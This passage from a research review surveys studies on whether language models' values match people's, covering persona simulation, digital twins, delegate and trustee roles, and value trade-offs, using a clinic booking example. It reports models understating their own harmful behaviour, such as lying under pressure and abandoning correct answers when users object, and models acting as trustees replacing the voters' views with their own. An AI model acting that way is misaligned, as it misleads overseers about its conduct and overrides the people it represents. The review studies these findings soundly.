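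Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025), in *ValueCompass*, found a similar contrast on security. They asked 112 people in seven countries about 56 values from Schwartz's work, in scenarios where AI helped with healthcare, education, writing or public services. Five models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek R1, answered the same questions. People often endorsed national security, and the models largely rejected it. In the interview study described earlier, models found security in people's words far more often than experts did. A model may therefore overestimate how much people care about a value that it rejects in its own answers.

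The best model in *ValueCompass* scored only 0.529 out of 1 for agreement with people, but this understates how much they agreed. Shen and colleagues used the F1 score and treated a rejected value as the result to detect, so values that both people and the model endorsed add nothing to the score. Suppose people reject 10 of the 56 values and a model rejects 20, including 8 of those 10. They agree on 42 values, or 75%, but the F1 score is 0.53. The lowest scores were for India, where only 16 people took part.

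#### How narrow is the range?

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, argue that models share a narrow, idealised set of values. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and used Schwartz's ten values to compare the answers with those of about 95,000 people from the World Values Survey, measuring how far each model's average was from the average for all people.

| | Distance from the human average |
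|---|---|
| Typical person | 0.53 |
| Doubao 1.5 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.61 |
| Rarest of five human types | 0.69 |
| Average of ten open models | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 | 0.97 |
| Average of twelve closed models | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.51 |

Most of the closed models lay well outside the usual human range, but Doubao and Claude Opus 4.6 did not. Nine of the twelve were closest to the rarest human type, people who score high on stimulation, power and self-direction and make up about 10% of respondents. Six of those nine were OpenAI models, so the count is weaker evidence of an industry-wide pattern than it appears. "Closest" can also be misleading, since none of the twelve had power among its top three values.

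The evidence that models' values are narrow is mixed as well. Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less in their answers than the people of any country did. But this compares one model answering repeatedly with thousands of different people, and one person answering repeatedly would presumably also vary less than a country. The narrowness matters more if the clinic wants the model to stand in for its patients than if it wants a consistent adviser.

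Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, found that models give a narrow range of reasons. They took 1,618 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum that Cheung and colleagues used and had GPT-4o mini reword them to make them harder for models to recognise. Ten models, including GPT-4o mini and o1, judged each dilemma as many times as people had and explained every verdict.

The ten values that models cited most made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, while people's top ten made up 35.2% of theirs. Nine values appeared on both lists. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. The models therefore mostly raised considerations that people also raise, but they seldom raised less common ones, so they would be most likely to overlook a person whose reasons are unusual.

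Russo and colleagues also compared verdicts:

gap = difference between the share of people and the share of the model's answers that call the act acceptable

GPT models had an average gap of 25 percentage points, which rose to 34 points for the dilemmas that divided people most. Much of this rise occurs because the models give the same verdict repeatedly. A model that always sided with the majority would have a gap of 5 points when 95% of people agreed and 45 points when 55% did. The models therefore understate disagreement, which is a form of false certainty, but the result doesn't show that they side with the minority.

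A model can also reach the same verdict as people for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, 2026) found that, in 500 moral cases, models often chose the same label as most people but gave different weight to considerations such as harm, respect and promise-keeping. For example, a model and a patient might both choose to keep Mrs Hale on the list, the model because removal could harm her and the patient because the clinic had promised her a place. If her condition improved enough that removal would no longer harm her, their choices would differ.

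### Where the skew comes from

None of these studies properly tested the popular explanation that models absorb the values of whoever wrote their training text. That would require training models on different collections of text and comparing their values. The evidence from Ghent is mixed. People who spent the most time online were among the best matched, which fits the explanation, but so were those who spent the least time online, who presumably wrote little of the training text.

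The evidence about the later stages of training is better. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of the same small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on different sets of example answers. They then asked the models 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

The choice of training examples made a large difference to the model's answers. On immigration, training Llama 3 3B on real conversations with an older ChatGPT model raised its probability of giving a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training on synthetic task instructions left neutrality almost unchanged and raised support by 15 points. The older ChatGPT often gave neutral or evasive replies, and Llama evidently learned to do the same.

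Developers usually follow this stage with preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. Bhatia and colleagues report that preference optimisation did little to change the models' values, because the two answers in a standard pair usually express similar ones. However, one optimisation method raised support for action on climate change by 27 points, while another raised it by 1. When the researchers built pairs whose answers clearly differed in values, preference optimisation could reshape a model's stance.

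Fine-tuning doesn't reliably bring a model's answers closer to people's, either. Zhang and colleagues compared models before and after instruction training. The training moved Qwen models almost directly towards the human average, but moved earlier Llama models in a quite different direction. Having models reason step by step changed their average scores by at most 0.056 on any of the ten values.

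Wightman and colleagues asked every question in English, so their results don't show whether the models would match Bulgarians better if asked in Bulgarian. A clinic with Bulgarian patients could test this by asking a model the same questions in both languages.

### Should a model match the population?

Those who want models to match people more closely worry about how models influence their users. Wightman and colleagues warn that models used by everyone may reinforce the values of already privileged groups. The experiments in which chatbots shifted people's values make this more plausible, although they did not test whether people moved towards a model's own defaults.

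Others doubt that matching is the right goal. Snoswell and colleagues criticise tests of moral competence for focusing mainly on whether models match human judgements. A majority can be wrong, and a model that copied it would be wrong too. A model could match some groups better by giving less support to equal rights for gay couples, which many people would consider worse. It is also unclear which population to match, since a model that perfectly fitted the average patient at the clinic could still ignore the few who depend on the bus.

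People may not want a model to share their values. Participants in *ValueCompass* considered values such as ambition, wealth and enjoying life irrelevant to AI. They wanted it to be fair and trustworthy, and many wanted it to stay neutral and under human control.

One compromise is to reproduce the range of human views. Russo and colleagues gave models sets of values drawn from people's comments on similar topics, which reduced the gap in verdicts by 64%. Some improvement was likely, because those comments came from the same dataset as the verdicts. A model that approves of an act 60% of the time, because 60% of people do, may also give opposite advice to two patients who ask the same question. In an earlier version of *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that users often see only one reply and suggest that this reply could set out several views.

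Whether a model's answers should match people's values is easier to settle for a particular task than for models in general. If a clinic uses a model to estimate what patients think, a mismatch between its answers and theirs is an error. If a patient asks for advice, the model's own answers don't need to match the patient's values, but its advice needs to give those values serious weight. A summary of letters should reflect what the writers said, even if the model's own answers would differ.

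### Do survey answers predict behaviour?

These survey results matter less if a model's answers have little to do with what it does. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how well models can describe their own behaviour. They ran nine evaluations, on problems such as lying under pressure and misusing tools, with models including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In one evaluation, they took many school and university subjects and measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each when the user objected. They then asked the model to predict those rates.

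| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with actual behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's account of itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's account of a conflict between its stated values | 0.09 |
| The model's account of itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's account of AI agents in general, after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

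The models were somewhat accurate about how AI systems behave, but not very accurate about how they themselves differed from other systems. When they had only a description, they understated their own harmful behaviour by 19 percentage points on average. The newest models were no better at identifying their own tendencies.

This is a reason for caution about survey answers rather than a direct test of them, because Blandfort and Pawar asked for predictions of specific behaviour, whereas values surveys cover general priorities. Blandfort and Pawar also cite studies in which models' stated preferences did predict behaviour in particular settings.

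The clinic could avoid the question by testing the model's summaries directly. It could give the model two batches of letters that differ only in how many writers want strict queue order, say 10% in one and 60% in the other, and compare how much of each summary covers that request. If Mr Doyle's view gets one sentence in both summaries, the clinic has found a slant that no values survey could have confirmed.

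## Answering on behalf of a named group or person

Some of the clinic's patients never return a survey. A manager who wants their views anyway could have a model fill in the missing forms, answering as those patients instead of giving its default answers. How well that works depends partly on what the manager can tell the model. For Mr Doyle, this might be:

- a demographic label, such as "a retired man of 74 from an outlying village";
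- a list of priorities, such as "tradition first, then security, then his family";
- a record of how he answered earlier surveys.

Using a label takes none of the patient's time, but the same label fits thousands of other men. A record of his own answers is specific to him but takes time to provide, and a patient willing to answer 500 questions would probably also answer one about booking.

### Demographic labels

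Demographic prompting means telling a model to answer as a member of a described group. *Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) argues that the way models learn makes two errors likely.

One problem is misportrayal, which means describing a group as outsiders see it. People seldom mention their identity when they write. A blind woman who posts about immigration probably won't say that she is blind, so a model can't connect her opinion with blindness. Text that does contain the words "blind person" may well come from someone sighted. When GPT-4 wrote about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border".

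The other is flattening. Training rewards models for predicting the likelier text, so Wang and colleagues expect them to lose the variety within a group. This part of the argument is weaker. Suppose 70% of villagers want appointments that fit the bus timetable and 30% want evening ones. If a model gives the bus answer a probability of p, its average penalty in standard training is:

penalty = −0.7 × ln(p) − 0.3 × ln(1 − p)

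The penalty is lowest (0.61) when p is 0.7 and rises to 1.39 when p is 0.99. A model that ignored the minority would incur a higher penalty, so learning to predict text doesn't by itself explain flattening. Later training, which teaches models to give one good answer, is a more likely cause.

To test for misportrayal, the researchers recruited 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. Some answered as themselves, and others answered as if they belonged to a group they were not in. The researchers then used six measures to check which set of answers was closer to those of four models from 2023. The table shows how often the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations.

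| Identity | What life is like for the group | Opinions, such as on immigration |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 comparisons | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

On questions of opinion, the models also misportrayed women and Generation Z in just over half of the comparisons. They showed no such pattern when judging whether a message was offensive. The group they misportrayed most consistently was White people, who rarely remark on their own race, so misportrayal is not limited to marginalised groups.

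Replacing "a Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought models' answers closer to those of real group members, though differences remained. Lutz, Sen and colleagues likewise found in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* that the wording of a description can significantly change how models portray a group.

#### When a label makes the match worse

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested 23 open models on a narrower task. They used 43,402 ratings by 971 people of how offensive, polite or intimate a short text was, on a five-point scale. For each text, they compared the spread of a group's ratings with the probabilities that a model gave to the five points:

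match = 1 − (average number of steps the model's ratings must move to become the group's ÷ 4)

effect of a label = match with the label − match without it

Without an identity label in the prompt, the models matched White raters better than Black or Asian ones. Adding labels did not correct this in models trained to follow instructions. Telling these models to answer as a Black person lowered their match with Black raters by 0.033 on average and by 0.074 for offensiveness. "Black woman" lowered it by 0.087 for offensiveness, equivalent to moving about a third of the ratings one step in the wrong direction. "White man" raised the match by 0.009 across the three tasks.

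Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that labels help majority groups and harm minority ones. This conclusion fits the results for race better than the results for education, where the label helped people who had only finished high school and harmed people with graduate degrees.

The labels did harm because the models exaggerated differences or invented them. In the table, ratings run from 0 to 1.

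| Group and task | How far the group differs from all raters | How far the label moved the models |
|---|---|---|
| Black raters, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Women, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Asian raters, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

Labels tended to raise ratings whichever group they named. This moved offensiveness ratings further from people's ratings but brought politeness ratings closer, because models given no label had rated emails as much less polite than people did. A label can therefore improve a score without giving the model any accurate information about the group.

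The researchers also tested 11 of the models before instruction training and found that labels improved the match for every group. These earlier versions also spread their probability much more evenly across the five ratings (0.92 against 0.27, where 1 is perfectly even). Both results suggest that later training is a source of the problem. However, the tests covered only English texts and models of up to 70 billion parameters.

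#### Labels in an opinion survey

Newer models have not solved the problem for opinions. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave 640 descriptions of Korean citizens to six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5. Each simulated citizen chose between two positions on eight questions about the environment and the low birth rate, and they compared the results with national surveys.

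| What GPT-6 Sol knew about the citizen | Average gap from the real survey |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41 percentage points |
| That the person was a Korean citizen | 39 points |
| Sex, age, education and region | 30 points |
| The same facts and a written life story | 31 points |

Four facts reduced the errors, but the life story did not reduce them further. The remaining errors were large. For example, all of the simulated citizens put flexible working ahead of higher parental-leave pay, compared with 61% of real people.

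The simulated citizens were no better than chance at showing which groups favour what. In 110 comparisons between groups, they matched the direction of the real difference 49 times and reversed it 51 times, with 10 ties. They were also far more alike than real people. Given the survey's original list of options, two simulated citizens of the same sex, age, education and region picked the same first and second choices 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people. If the clinic simulated 20 retired villagers this way, it might get back 20 nearly identical forms.

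### Stated priorities

If the manager already knows what Mr Doyle cares about, the model only has to work out what follows from that, without guessing his values from his age. *CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill with 345 high-stakes dilemmas. In one, a bank teller faces dismissal for accidentally paying a customer $900 too much, and her branch could take the money back from the customer's account. The model reads about a character who cares about protecting colleagues, about the customer's consent, or about both. It then answers "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" to whether the character would find the withdrawal acceptable.

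The 14 models' accuracy fell by 42.95 percentage points on average when a character's values changed. In these cases, a character who had favoured one value came to care equally about both, so the right answer changed to "ambiguous". Models also struggled with that answer when a character had been torn between the values from the start, so the drop may not mean that they fail to keep up when people change their minds.

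| Model | Clear priority, before the change | Torn, after the change | Torn from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.6% | 51.3% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5 | 97.5% | 59.9% | 24.1% |
| Mistral 123B | 96.8% | 68.4% | 62.9% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 93.9% | 37.4% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.0% | 24.6% | 26.5% |

Across all 14 models, accuracy averaged 49% for characters who had become torn and 43% for those who had always been torn, so the change itself can't explain the drop. When a character's values were challenged but stayed the same, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek 3.1 lost only 4 to 5 points. Two people who answered the questions for 50 of the dilemmas got 92.8% right, so the task is clear enough for people to answer.

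Mr Doyle might well be torn once he hears how long some very sick patients wait. A model acting for him would probably still report a firm view, and the clinic would wrongly count him as a supporter or an opponent. Asking the model "What would Mr Doyle accept?" instead of telling it "You are Mr Doyle" may help a little, because the models generally followed a given value better when the question concerned a third party.

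#### Do simulated values fit together?

One of a person's stated priorities also gives clues about the rest. According to Schwartz's circle of values, a man who puts tradition first will probably value conformity too and care less about excitement. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) checked whether simulated people show this pattern. Six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, completed the PVQ-RR questionnaire 300 times with each of five prompts.

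The researchers calculated how the nineteen values correlated across each set of 300. They turned the correlations into a map on which values that rise and fall together lie close together, then rotated it to fit a map of the human answers that Schwartz and Cieciuch pooled. The mismatch is the sum of the squared distances between each value's positions on the two maps. The table's figures come from an earlier version of the paper, *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024), and average the six models' results at the more random of two settings.

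| What the prompt supplied | Average mismatch |
|---|---|
| The questionnaire alone | 0.67 |
| Age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.42 |
| A title and surname | 0.36 |
| A short description of a person | 0.34 |
| One value that matters to the person | 0.15 |

Naming a single value in the prompt worked best because the models also rated neighbouring values highly and opposite values low. This is good evidence that they can infer a plausible set of values from one priority, but it doesn't show that the simulated people resemble real ones, because nobody compared them individually. The prompts also used values from all around the circle, which itself helps produce a circular pattern.

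Mr Doyle's values may be less consistent than the answers a model gives for him. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites later work in which models answered "too consistently", and in which neither persona prompts nor fine-tuning reproduced the correlations in the World Values Survey. If he loves both old customs and fast motorbikes, a model told only about the customs would probably leave out the motorbikes.

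### Records of one person's answers

A digital twin should be able to capture such oddities, since it has data about one real person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* is the broadest test so far. It tested twins based on people's answers to more than 500 questions, which took each person almost two and a half hours. In 19 new studies, 1,784 of those people and their twins answered the same questions, on subjects from hiring algorithms to political donations. Most of the results come from GPT-4.1.

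The researchers measured accuracy by dividing the average distance between a person's answer and the twin's by the length of the scale, then subtracting the result from 1. They also calculated the correlation across people for each of 164 outcomes.

| Basis for the answers | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| The model with no personal data | 0.734 | 0.08 |
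| The model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| The model with the full record | 0.748 | 0.20 |

An accuracy of 75% is only 12 percentage points above the 63% that random answers reach. Twins given the full record were not significantly more accurate than those given the demographic facts, but the correlation improved. Correlation can improve without accuracy improving. Suppose two patients rate the importance of a short wait at 2 and 4. Twins that answer 3 and 3 are each off by one point, as are twins that answer 3 and 5, but only the second pair shows which patient cares more.

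A correlation of 0.20 is still weak. If ratings follow a bell curve and Mr Doyle's twin rates strict queue order above average, there is only about a 56% chance that he does too. Twins are more useful for estimating averages, but still not very useful. By the researchers' rough calculation, an average from the twins is about as accurate as one from ten randomly chosen people, and the clinic could ring ten patients in an afternoon.

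Twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. A twin's answers were also closer to those of the model with no personal data (average distance 0.175) than to those of the person it represented (0.252). No version had an average correlation above 0.232, including those that used other models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Twins distorted opinions as well as flattening them. They expressed more trust in other people than the people they simulated did, more acceptance of hiring by algorithm, and more support for government regulation of fees and surcharges. Nudo (2025) found that simulated social media users given more of a real user's history wrote more coherently and stuck more closely to that user's politics, but also became more extreme and more abusive than the user. DAPLab, a Columbia University group that works on the twins, reports that richer descriptions can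 skew answers in a progressive direction.

### Is 77% a good score?

Gudiño-Rosero (2026) reports a higher figure in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a doctoral thesis about software that could represent citizens on individual policies. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 people compared pairs of proposals from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro, making 8,719 choices in all. Gudiño-Rosero fine-tuned six models on data from half the participants and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was 76.7% for Llama 2 7B and about 70% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B.

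The thesis calls such models digital twins, but they predicted the answers of people in the test half from facts such as age, education and political orientation, without access to any answers those people had given. The result is therefore evidence about how well demographic labels, combined with training on other people's answers, predict a person's answers.

Whether 77% is good depends on what a simpler method would score and on how often people repeat their own choices:

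share of possible improvement = (accuracy − baseline) ÷ (ceiling − baseline)

Guessing is right 50% of the time. If people would repeat 90% of their choices, a model with 77% accuracy has gained 27 of the 40 percentage points possible over guessing, or about two-thirds.

Gudiño-Rosero also used a tougher baseline, the "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing people always choose Lula's proposals and right-wing people always choose Bolsonaro's. When left-wing participants chose between one of Lula's proposals and one that wasn't his, the rule was right 71% of the time and every model was right at least 80% of the time. The models also scored between 65% and 77% on pairs from the same candidate's programme, where the rule can't make a prediction, so their predictions evidently reflected more than party loyalty.

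Another check would be to compare the model with a rule that always picks the more popular proposal. If 70% of people prefer the favourite in a typical pair, this rule scores 70% without using any information about the individual. The same model would then have gained only 7 of the 20 possible points above that baseline, or about a third. The rule could do well here because the sample leaned left. All six models were also more accurate for left-wing participants than for conservatives or centrists, so the average overstates how well they would represent a conservative.

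### When simulated people deliberate

The clinic might hope that discussing the booking rules first would make simulated patients more realistic. Jang and colleagues put their simulated Koreans into groups of six, with three on each side of a question. Over three rounds, 35% to 50% changed sides. They replied to one another more as the discussion went on, and nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave.

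Agents mostly moved towards a position that the model favoured, whatever the others had said, although the movement looked like persuasion. When each agent saw only its own earlier remarks, the groups in five of the six models ended up with nearly the same positions as when agents could see each other's. Groups that began unanimous also tended to finish close to groups that had begun evenly split. Reminding each agent of its starting position sharply reduced the movement, so a designer can make a simulated public look open-minded or stubborn by adding or removing that one-line reminder.

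The researchers then compared the models with a 2017 panel of South Korean citizens who spent three days discussing whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. For each model, the researchers created 498 agents from the records of people surveyed at the start, using their age, sex, province, occupation and party. The table shows the share in favour of resuming, among those who took a side.

| | At the start | After reading about both sides | After discussion |
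|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% |

With all six models, the simulated discussion ended with a majority for stopping construction, although the real panel had recommended the opposite. The simulation was much simpler than the real event, which had moderators and expert speakers, and it represented each person with only five facts. The agents did usually identify which groups were more in favor of the reactors. But a clinic that relied on such a discussion could adopt a rule its patients would have voted down.

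*To Mask or to Mirror* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) kept the human conversation and simulated only the judgements that followed. The 748 participants discussed a survival task in groups of four, and each group elected a leader to complete it. When names and genders were visible, the groups elected men 65% of the time, although men did no better at the task. On average, the elected leader scored 14.5% below the best member. When participants used animal pseudonyms, the share of men elected fell to 55%.

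Models then read the transcripts and voted as the participants. With identities visible, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the same leader as the human group 46% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and reproduced the preference for men. Claude 3.5 Haiku rarely matched the human choice, but the leaders it chose scored only about 2% below the best member.

Qian and colleagues describe Gemini as mirroring human bias and Claude as masking it. Claude's result is probably also partly due to flattening. Each simulated member also did the task, and in 93% of the Claude groups a man tied with someone who was not a man for the best score, compared with 36% of human groups. These ties made it harder for the Claude groups to make a poor choice.

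### Delegate or trustee

Copying patients' biases helps a model predict how they would vote, but it is a fault if the clinic wants a good decision. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) connects this choice to an old argument about whether politicians should be delegates, who vote as their constituents would, or trustees, who vote for what they think is best for their constituents. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's approach to the electors of Bristol in 1774.

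To compare the two roles, they had GPT-4o write profiles of 100 imaginary American voters. As a delegate, a model predicted each voter's choice on a policy. As a trustee, it estimated how much each option would benefit the voter and combined the estimates. One version used this formula:

benefit = w × short-term benefit + (1 − w) × long-term benefit

Suppose a model estimates that strict queue order would give Mr Doyle a short-term benefit of 70 but a long-term benefit of only 40, since he is likely to need urgent care one day. It estimates 40 and 60 for urgency-first booking. If w, the weight on short-term benefit, is 0.8, strict order wins by 64 to 44. If w is 0.2, urgency-first booking wins by 56 to 46. Whoever sets w therefore decides the vote of Mr Doyle, who has seen neither the weight nor the estimates.

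Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, took both roles. The table shows how often each model's votes on contested policies, such as immigration and the minimum wage, matched the answer it gave when no voter was specified.

| Voter profile | As delegate | As long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | 19% | 62% |
| Independent | 78% | 81% |
| Democrat | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
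| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

Acting as a trustee, the model largely replaced the views of Republican profiles with its own. Support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92% on average across the models.

The case for trustees rests on five subjects where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions. On these subjects, three of the four models voted closer to expert opinion as trustees than as delegates. However, every model's default answer already agreed with the experts, so drifting towards the default would have produced the same improvement. The study therefore can't separate better judgement from the model's own opinion. Because the voters were imaginary, it also couldn't ask them whether either role served them well.

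A delegate also has to use judgement. Mr Doyle has never told the clinic what he thinks of online booking, so a delegate would have to guess, and a poor guess could overrule him just as a trustee would. A delegate is still the right role for a survey, because the clinic is asking what patients want. A trustee's view belongs in advice that the patient can reject. Fulay and colleagues think users should know when a system is acting as a trustee.

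### Replacing people or adding to them

Some objections to replacing people with language models would remain even if the models were more accurate. Wang and colleagues point to a long history of outsiders speaking for disabled people. Researchers have blindfolded sighted volunteers instead of asking blind people, and carers have pressed for medical treatment when many autistic people wanted less stigma and better accommodation. Simulating a patient's answers to a form also leaves the real patient with no say, including no chance to object to the questions.

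Wang and colleagues nevertheless accept some uses, such as pilot studies, research that would otherwise cost too much, and tasks that would expose people to distressing material. The Brazilian thesis offers another use, which is filling gaps around real answers. A random sample of participants, combined with a model's predictions for the rest, gave a better estimate of what all 267 people wanted than the sample alone, and the researcher could check the predictions against people's actual choices. The predictions need not come from a language model, though. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* cites a 2026 study in which an ordinary statistical model did as well as the best simulated respondents.

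Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated discussions to find arguments rather than to count votes. They did not test whether the arguments match those of real people, but a clinic could easily do so. If a simulated villager asks for evening appointments, the manager can add that option to the next survey and see whether any patients choose it.

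## Weighing values that conflict

Even a clinic that knew exactly what its patients cared about would still have to choose a booking rule, and every rule serves some values at the expense of others. The simplest way to compare rules is to score how well each one serves each value, multiply the scores by weights, and add up the results:

total for an option = sum of (weight of each value × how well the option serves it)

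Suppose the clinic's manager scores two rules out of 10 on three values.

| | Equal treatment | Preventing harm | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict queue order | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| Urgent cases first | 5 | 9 | 3 |

If the weights are 0.4 for equal treatment, 0.4 for preventing harm and 0.2 for predictability, strict order beats urgency-first booking by 6.4 to 6.2. Moving 0.1 of the weight from equal treatment to preventing harm makes urgency-first booking win by 6.6 to 5.8. If predictability stays at 0.2, urgency-first booking wins whenever the weight on equal treatment is below 0.38. A manager who can't say whether that weight should be 0.35 or 0.40 therefore can't use the weighted sum to decide.

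### What a sum leaves out

Some options should arguably be ruled out before their scores on each value are weighted and added up. A rule that displayed every patient's diagnosis in the waiting room would let people see why someone else went first, and might score very well for predictability. With enough weight on predictability, the rule would get the highest total. Anyone who believes patients have a right to confidentiality would rule it out first and compare only the remaining options.

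Adding up the scores also produces a winner unless the totals are exactly equal. A margin of 0.2 points means little when the scores are rough guesses, and it may be more honest to call the result a tie and toss a coin. Sometimes someone other than the manager should decide, such as a doctor, who would know better how much harm a month's delay does.

There may also be a third option, such as booking 70 appointments in order of referral and keeping 30 for urgent cases. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) added compromises and other alternatives to 307 dilemmas. People and models consistently preferred the compromises, and agreed with each other more when choosing among the alternatives. Tests that allow only two answers may therefore exaggerate how much models differ from people.

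Finally, adding considerations together works only if each counts for the same amount whatever accompanies it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, tested this by asking ten models which of two people was morally better, describing each person first by one act and then by two. Adding up the ratings of the separate acts explained 73% of the variation in the ratings of the pairs. However, people with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong outranked people with two minor virtues by 35 Elo points on average, even though their sums were nearly equal. That lead gives about a 55% chance of being judged better in a comparison, so the models came close to adding. Human judges don't simply add either, since in a 1974 study that the paper cites, the worst deed dominated their judgement of someone who had done both good and bad.

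### Two patients and one kidney

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave nine models a starker choice, in which two patients need a kidney and only one is available. The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. To compare them with people, the researchers reused three sets of patients from earlier experiments:

- Fourteen pairs varied age, drinks per day and number of dependent children. Nine pairs differed in one trait and five in several.
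- Twenty-eight pairs compared every combination of two ages (30 and 70), two drinking habits, and good health or skin cancer in remission. In the original experiment, 289 people had judged them.
- A third set, which 150 people had judged, mixed clear cases with cases designed to divide opinion.

When only one trait differed, the models mostly agreed with people in favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers. They agreed less reliably about how many dependants a patient had. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to favour the patient with fewer dependants, while most people favoured the one with more.

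Differences were larger when traits conflicted. The table shows how often four types of patient won their comparisons in the second set. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked all eight types in the same order as people did.

| Patient | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, heavy drinker, healthy | 60% | 72% | 43% |
| Old, light drinker, healthy | 58% | 47% | 68% |
| Young, heavy drinker, past cancer | 42% | 53% | 34% |
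| Old, light drinker, past cancer | 41% | 31% | 51% |

DeepSeek ranked every younger patient above every older one, and Llama ranked every light drinker above every heavy one, regardless of their other traits. Like DeepSeek, people generally give age more weight than drinking, but they might still choose an older patient over a young heavy drinker in poor health.

These rankings partly depended on the set-up. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking first when they could see their earlier answers, but age first when they judged each pair separately. Neither ranking should be read as the model's settled view of what matters.

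In the third set, the models matched people on the clear cases but often sided with the minority on the divisive ones. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and to how much the patient would work afterwards, and less to time already spent waiting, which is Mr Doyle's main argument for the queue.

### How rarely models hesitate

People chose the less popular patient in 17% of their answers to the first set, while no model departed from its own usual choice in more than about 6%. This comparison has the same weakness as comparing one model's repeated answers with a whole country's.

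Dickerson and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a coin toss as a third answer, to let respondents express indecision. People used it across most of the scenarios. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it much less than people did, and the other models hardly ever used it. Replacing the coin toss with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

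It isn't obvious that models should copy people's indecision. *Who gets the kidney?*, a Penn State news article (Fetzer, 2026), quotes Hosseini's suggestion that people may express indecision because "they don't want to accept agency". A clinic would want a model to express indecision because a case is finely balanced, rather than to avoid responsibility.

The researchers tried to correct four open models by fine-tuning them on 30 decisions from each of 132 people, then tested how well they predicted each person's next ten. Qwen 3 14B improved most, from 58% to 77% accuracy when it had to pick a patient and from 45% to 66% when it could also toss a coin. A decision tree, a simple statistical method, trained on the same decisions scored 78% on the first task and 64% on the second.

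Fine-tuning also made the models toss the coin more often, at roughly the rate people did, but usually in the wrong cases. More than 60% of their coin tosses came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had tossed the coin.

#### Newer models and real medical dilemmas

Newer models seem just as decisive. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 50 clinical dilemmas with two medically reasonable options, asking each question ten times. Eleven models gave the same recommendation all ten times in at least half of the cases. The models were no less consistent in the 24 cases where neither option had the support of more than 70% of a panel of 25 American doctors.

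The models' written answers usually mentioned values on both sides before recommending one option, so a balanced explanation is poor evidence that the decision was close for the model. When the researchers no longer required a choice, about 99% of answers still recommended one option, but the cases had been written to make delay difficult. The researchers also asked each doctor only once, so an individual doctor might have been as consistent as the models.

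Chandak and colleagues also estimated how much weight each model gave to autonomy, acting in the patient's interest, avoiding harm, and justice. They recorded whether each option promoted or violated each value, then found the weights that best predicted the model's recommendations. Eight of the 12 models fell within the range of individual doctors. The other four, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, gave autonomy 6% to 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the doctors as a group. The exact weights are uncertain, because when other doctors relabelled the options, only two models kept the same ranking of all four values.

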